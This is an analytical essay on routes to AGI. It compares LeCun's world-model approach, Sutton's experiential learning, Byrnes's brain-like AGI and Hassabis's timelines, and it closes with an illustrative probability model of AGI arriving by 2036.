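LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. He left Meta in November 2025 after 12 years and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, to build world models. One of his arguments compares the text that models read with what a small child sees, as IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* reports:

text: 20–30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 60–90 terabytes

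vision by age four: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A four-year-old has therefore taken in about as much raw data as the largest language models. But bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next. Blind children grow up intelligent, and current models already train on images and video as well as text. The comparison is a good reason to think video holds a lot of untapped data, but it doesn't show that AGI needs that data.

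LeCun's argument about planning is better. To act sensibly, a system has to predict the results of its possible actions, and he told an audience in Delhi in February 2026 that language models can't do this, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. He also thinks that predicting every detail of what comes next works for language, which consists of separate symbols, but fails for continuous, noisy data such as video. Nobody can predict how every leaf on a tree will move, and a model trained to do so will waste most of its computation.

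His alternative is to predict an abstract description of the future. Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf:

1. A neural network called an encoder converts the current camera image into a list of numbers, its representation.
2. A second network, the predictor, takes that list and a proposed movement, and outputs the list it expects for the next image.
3. The arm moves, and another encoder converts the real next image into a list.
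4. Training adjusts the networks to bring the predicted list closer to the real one.

In symbols, training reduces:

error = distance between predictor(encoder(image now), action) and encoder′(next image)

Training could fail by making the networks produce the same list for every image, since that would make the error zero. One way to prevent this is to make encoder′ a slowly updated copy of the first encoder that training doesn't adjust directly. The networks never have to redraw the image, so the encoder can discard information about the leaves outside the window and keep the position of the cup.

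To plan, the system also encodes a picture of the goal. It uses the predictor to test many sequences of movements and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It then makes the first movement in that sequence, observes the result and repeats the process. LeCun described the same use of predictions in a talk that Brown University (2026) covered.

### What world models have done so far

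Researchers at Meta tested this design on real robots while LeCun was still there. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. In two labs absent from its training data, arms using the model picked up an object and placed it correctly in 65% to 80% of attempts, depending on the object. Planning each movement took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a model that generates video. However, the researchers supplied pictures of the intermediate stages as well as the goal, so the model had to plan only short stretches.

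Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) found that an earlier version could tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, 98% of the time on one test of intuitive physics. Language models that accept video did little better than chance. But on a harder version of the test that Meta published a few months later, video models were also close to chance, while people were nearly perfect.

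Agents can also practise inside world models. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap's *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes an agent that learned to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* from recorded play and from practice inside its own model of the game, without playing the game itself. Collecting a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and the agent succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts.

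These achievements are real but small compared with what language models did in the same period. In August 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch reviewed the field in *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* and found qualitative progress but no head-to-head wins over language models. AMI had published theory papers but no model or demonstration. FutureSearch gave a 15% chance that a world model from AMI would beat leading language models on a recognized benchmark before 2028. The estimate is low partly because AMI would have to release a system, compare it with language models, and have the result widely accepted or independently verified.

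LeCun doesn't give a probability or a year for human-level AI in his recent statements. In February 2026 he said it was still years away. In June he said it would not happen next year and called improving language models "kind of a slow way" to get there, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). That description implies that language models could eventually get there, but in other interviews he has called them a dead end. He has been more specific about products, telling the BBC in July that he hoped for industrial uses in 2027. FutureSearch put the median date for AMI's first public release at May 2028, with an 80% range from March 2027 to January 2031.

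### Sutton and learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, thinks AI still needs to learn from the consequences of its own actions. In a July 17 speech in Shanghai, reported in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* (金, 2026), Sutton argued that companies have used up much of the best human data, and that a model that only imitates people has no goal, so it can't tell whether its behavior is good. An agent that learns from experience gets a reward from its surroundings, and its supply of data grows as it becomes able to do more.

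Sutton also wants agents to keep learning indefinitely. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab on the premise that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimates that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also considers catastrophic forgetting, where learning something new erases something old, "totally curable" with the ideas behind a method called continual backpropagation.

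The published evidence is narrower than that. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, showed in 2024 that ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn when trained on one task after another. On a long series of image-recognition tasks, accuracy on each new task fell from 89% to 77%. Continual backpropagation fixed this by regularly resetting a small share of the least useful units. It doesn't solve the separate problem of networks forgetting earlier tasks, and the networks tested were tiny by current standards.

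Sutton has given odds for human-level AI: one in four within five years and 50% within fifteen, according to IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*. The interview dates from 2025, so he meant roughly 2030 and 2040. He said that breakthroughs were still needed, above all in learning from experience and in planning at a higher level than individual movements. The odds are a personal judgement, but they imply yearly rates:

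first five years: 1 − 0.75^(1/5) ≈ 5.6% a year

next ten years: 1 − (0.50 ÷ 0.75)^(1/10) ≈ 4% a year

So a leading critic of language models expected AGI earlier than the median academic in the 2023 survey.

### Byrnes and brain-like AGI

Byrnes, whose breakdown of algorithmic progress appeared earlier, expects AGI to work more like a brain. He thinks much of the human brain runs one fairly simple, general-purpose learning method, which innate drives steer toward things like food and company. A brain that evolved for foraging can learn to fly aircraft or prove theorems without a teacher who has already done so. He believes language models get most of their ability by imitating people who learned that way.

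If the method is simple, researchers might find it through a single insight and need little else to exploit it. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research separate a version that looks unimpressive from superintelligence, which he expects to need relatively little computing power. A team of 30 could do that work in a year or less. The argument implies that the final stage of research would be short, but it doesn't provide a date because nobody knows when the insight will come.

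Past experience is evidence against such a short final stage. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and most of the transformer's advantage appeared only at large scale. Byrnes would have to reply that earlier methods were incomplete and needed scale to compensate, but nobody can test that claim until a complete method exists.

### Hassabis's middle position

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, thinks AGI will require scaling up current systems and may also need one or two further breakthroughs. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he expected AGI in "five to 10 years". By May he thought it possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026). In October The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* that he expected it in two to three years. These forecasts are the judgements of someone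 who sees unreleased models but also has a company to promote.

According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead development of Google's Gemini models, also thinks today's models still lack the ability to learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs, though he would probably have called them AGI if he had seen them seven years ago.

Hassabis's latest date leaves very little time for a breakthrough followed by a long scale-up. The date makes sense if he thinks the missing pieces are nearly ready, or that a company with Google's chips could add them to an existing model within months. The main practical difference between him and LeCun is that LeCun wants a new foundation rather than additions to existing models.

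### Checking the claimed limits

In July 2026 Sutton said that current systems can pass on human knowledge but can't discover any of their own. Four months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude, the company's AI model, completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Even though a person took part, the proof is very hard to reconcile with Sutton's claim.

Sutton's complaint about goals and rewards also no longer describes whole systems, though it fits pretraining. Reasoning models go through large amounts of reinforcement learning as well, Sutton's own field, which rewards them for success. AlphaProof, a mathematical system he gives as an example of learning from experience, builds on a language model. Beyond this, he wants systems to keep learning during use, with goals that don't depend on a company preparing the tasks.

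LeCun's claim about consequences matters less in software than in the physical world. An AI that completes three-hour programming tasks 80% of the time must either predict what its changes will do or notice and repair the damage. Repair is much easier in software, where an agent can run a test and undo a mistake, than in the physical world, where a robot can't undo dropping a glass.

A day or so after Elon Musk greeted the Riemann proof as the arrival of superintelligence, LeCun replied that there are still no level-5 autonomous cars, which could drive anywhere a person can. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do untrained. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes two objections from other users. One was that self-driving taxis already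 carry passengers, which is true, though only in certain areas. The other was that the teenager has had 17 years of training. That partly concedes LeCun's point, since those years include almost no driving and instead provide a general model of the world.

Of Yann LeCun's criticisms of language models, the one about memory has held up best. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* includes his criticism that a language model works within a fixed span of text and doesn't learn lastingly from new experience. Agents now keep notes and companies release new versions often, but a model generally doesn't improve from a week on the job as a new employee would. Vinyals accepts this criticism, and the AI Futures Project's Kokotajlo takes it seriously.

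Critics of language models have lost some credibility as models have repeatedly passed supposed limits. A reply in an Astral Codex Ten discussion of *AI 2027* made the same point but conceded that there were still good objections about speed and uneven abilities. A critic's failed predictions make the next one less likely to be right, but they aren't independent tests of whether a model can learn on the job.

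Whether LeCun's argument conflicts with a forecast also depends on the milestone. Most of his best examples involve bodies, and an AI doesn't need one to design experiments or write code. He could be right about cats and robots while the AI Futures Project is right about automated research in 2027. An inability to learn from few examples, however, would be a problem for both robotics and automated research.

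### The money for other routes

AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, the largest first round in European history. The company was valued at $3.5 billion before the investment. Its backers include Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alex LeBrun, who once led engineering in Meta's research lab, runs the company. FutureSearch thinks the money could support a team of 30 to 50 people for years.

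Other founders have also raised money. The valuation of World Labs, founded by computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, rose from about $1 billion to $5 billion. That of Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, rose from $5 billion to $32 billion in under a year, though the company disclosed little about its method. Sutton left Keen, game programmer John Carmack's company, to start Oak Lab in July 2026, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026).

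These sums are small by the standards of the boom. Anthropic spent about $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so AMI's entire round would have covered:

1.03 ÷ (10 ÷ 92 days) ≈ 9.5 days

In February 2026, Money.bg's *Един от създателите на технологията зад ChatGPT е убеден*, a retelling of a Quartz article, called world models a side bet. The largest investments still went to language-model companies. But start-up funding understates the work on alternatives, because the big companies do some of it themselves. For example, Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates virtual worlds that agents can practise in.

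The routes also overlap more than LeCun's speeches suggest. LeBrun told TechCrunch in July that world models complement language models rather than replace them. *V-JEPA 2* and the *Minecraft* agent both use transformers, as language models do, but with a different training objective. If AGI turns out to be a language model with a learned world model attached, people will disagree about whether that was a paradigm shift, and forecasts that depend on the answer will be hard to score.

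### Whether the boom crowds out its successor

LeCun thinks the generative AI boom hinders research into other approaches. In December 2025 he said Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotized" by generative AI and that anyone pursuing his kind of research had to leave for somewhere like Paris (Fortune, 2025). His own experience supports this view. AMI began as a project inside Meta, and he says the environment became less favorable when the company concentrated on catching up with its competitors. In 2024 François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark, went further, giving his opinion that the emphasis on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports this opinion but gives no calculation behind the figure.

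Some data suggest that AI research is narrowing. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) found that the diversity of topics in AI papers had stopped growing. It also found that work involving companies was less varied and more influential than purely academic work. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found that the share of new AI PhDs in North America who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to about 70% in 2020.

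Both datasets end before ChatGPT, so they don't cover the present boom. One would also expect a field to narrow when a method works. Researchers who moved from support vector machines to deep learning after 2012 made the field less diverse, and most of them were right to move. To show that crowding out delays AGI, someone would need evidence that the neglected ideas were good.

The opposite view is that the AI boom is producing everything a successor to language models would need. Chips that train language models can train most other neural networks, and AMI has hired from Meta, Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories. A company with no product probably could not have raised a billion dollars in 2015, but investors have since watched one method succeed and are now willing to fund a few others that are unlikely to work.

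How much the chips would help depends on which successor arrives. A video-based world model could use a large data center right away. Oak Lab wants an AI that learns in real time on about the 20 watts a brain uses, and Byrnes also expects modest computing requirements. If either is right, the hundreds of billions spent on chips will have little effect on the new method's arrival, and researchers will matter more.

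If language models disappoint, investors will most need a new method, but they might also stop funding AI. LeCun complains that hundreds of billions of dollars depend on language models reaching human-level intelligence. If he is right that they won't, a crash in AI investment could hurt his own company. The damage would be smaller if customers kept paying for the models as useful tools, as he expects.

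### Turning the position into a forecast

The two-part calculation applied earlier to AAAI's question can also include the time it takes to find a new method and scale it up. Suppose there is a 70% chance that present methods suffice, and a 90% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 if they do. If they don't, suppose somebody finds the missing method with a chance of 5% a year from 2027, and companies then need five years to scale it up. The discovery has to come by the end of 2031 to count:

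chance of discovery in five years: 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

AGI by 2036: 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 23% ≈ 70%

All these inputs are invented for illustration. Now suppose that funding for alternative methods doubles and raises the yearly chance from 5% to 7%:

chance of discovery in five years: 1 − 0.93⁵ ≈ 30%

AGI by 2036: 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30% ≈ 72%

Doubling spending adds only two percentage points to the total. This assumes a middling return, with the discovery rate growing roughly with the square root of spending. If discovery responded as weakly as software progress does in GATE, where doubling the budget speeds progress up by 10%, the total would barely rise above 70%. If the discovery rate doubled with spending, the total would be 75%.

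The first number, the probability that present methods suffice, matters most because it sets the weights on two very different forecasts, 90% and 23%. Raising it by ten percentage points raises the total by almost seven. The 90% has about as much effect per point, but people disagree far less about it than about the first number, for which informed estimates range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

| Chance that present methods suffice | 5% a year, five-year scale-up | 7% a year, five-year scale-up | 5% a year, two-year scale-up | 7% a year, two-year scale-up |
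|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83% | 84% | 84% | 85% |
| 70% | 70% | 72% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 56% | 60% | 62% | 67% |
| 20% | 36% | 42% | 45% | 53% |

A shorter scale-up raises the forecast because it leaves more years for a discovery. If scale-up takes two years instead of five, any discovery by the end of 2034 is in time, and the chance of one rises from 23% to 34%. In the 70% row, this raises the forecast slightly more than doubling the funding does. Together, the two changes add 17 points in the bottom row, so critics of language models have the most reason to care about how much money alternatives receive.

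The same arithmetic gives a rough way to settle the argument about the boom. Suppose crowding out lowers the yearly chance of discovery from 5% to 3.5%, while the chips and staff that the boom leaves behind shorten the scale-up from five years to two:

1 − 0.965⁸ ≈ 25%; 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 25% ≈ 70%

The two effects almost cancel, so LeCun and his opponents could both be right about how the boom works and have little reason to disagree about how it affects the date of AGI.

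Sutton's odds fit this framework well. Interpolating between his two figures, and adjusting for AGI not having arrived yet, gives about a 37% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. The framework gives the same result if we assume a discovery rate of 5% a year, a one-year scale-up, and no chance that present methods suffice. A short scale-up would also be consistent with Sutton's hope of running AGI on 20 watts.

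Some advocates' beliefs don't fit a constant yearly chance, though. LeCun thinks he already has the right design and mainly needs to develop it. If the forecaster gives a 20% chance that the missing method already exists in some laboratory and will be at full scale within ten years, the second branch rises from 23% to 38% and the total to 74%. If Kokotajlo is right that automated research would soon find any missing methods, the yearly chance would rise over time, which also favors earlier dates.

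The 70% should change as the years pass. Suppose the forecaster expects that, if present methods suffice, there is a 70% chance of AGI by the end of 2031, and that date passes without it. Nothing from the other branch could have arrived by then, because any new method would still be scaling up:

0.7 × 0.3 ÷ (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3) ≈ 41%

The forecaster would then think it more likely than not that AGI needs a new method, and would mainly have to estimate the discovery rate and scale-up time.
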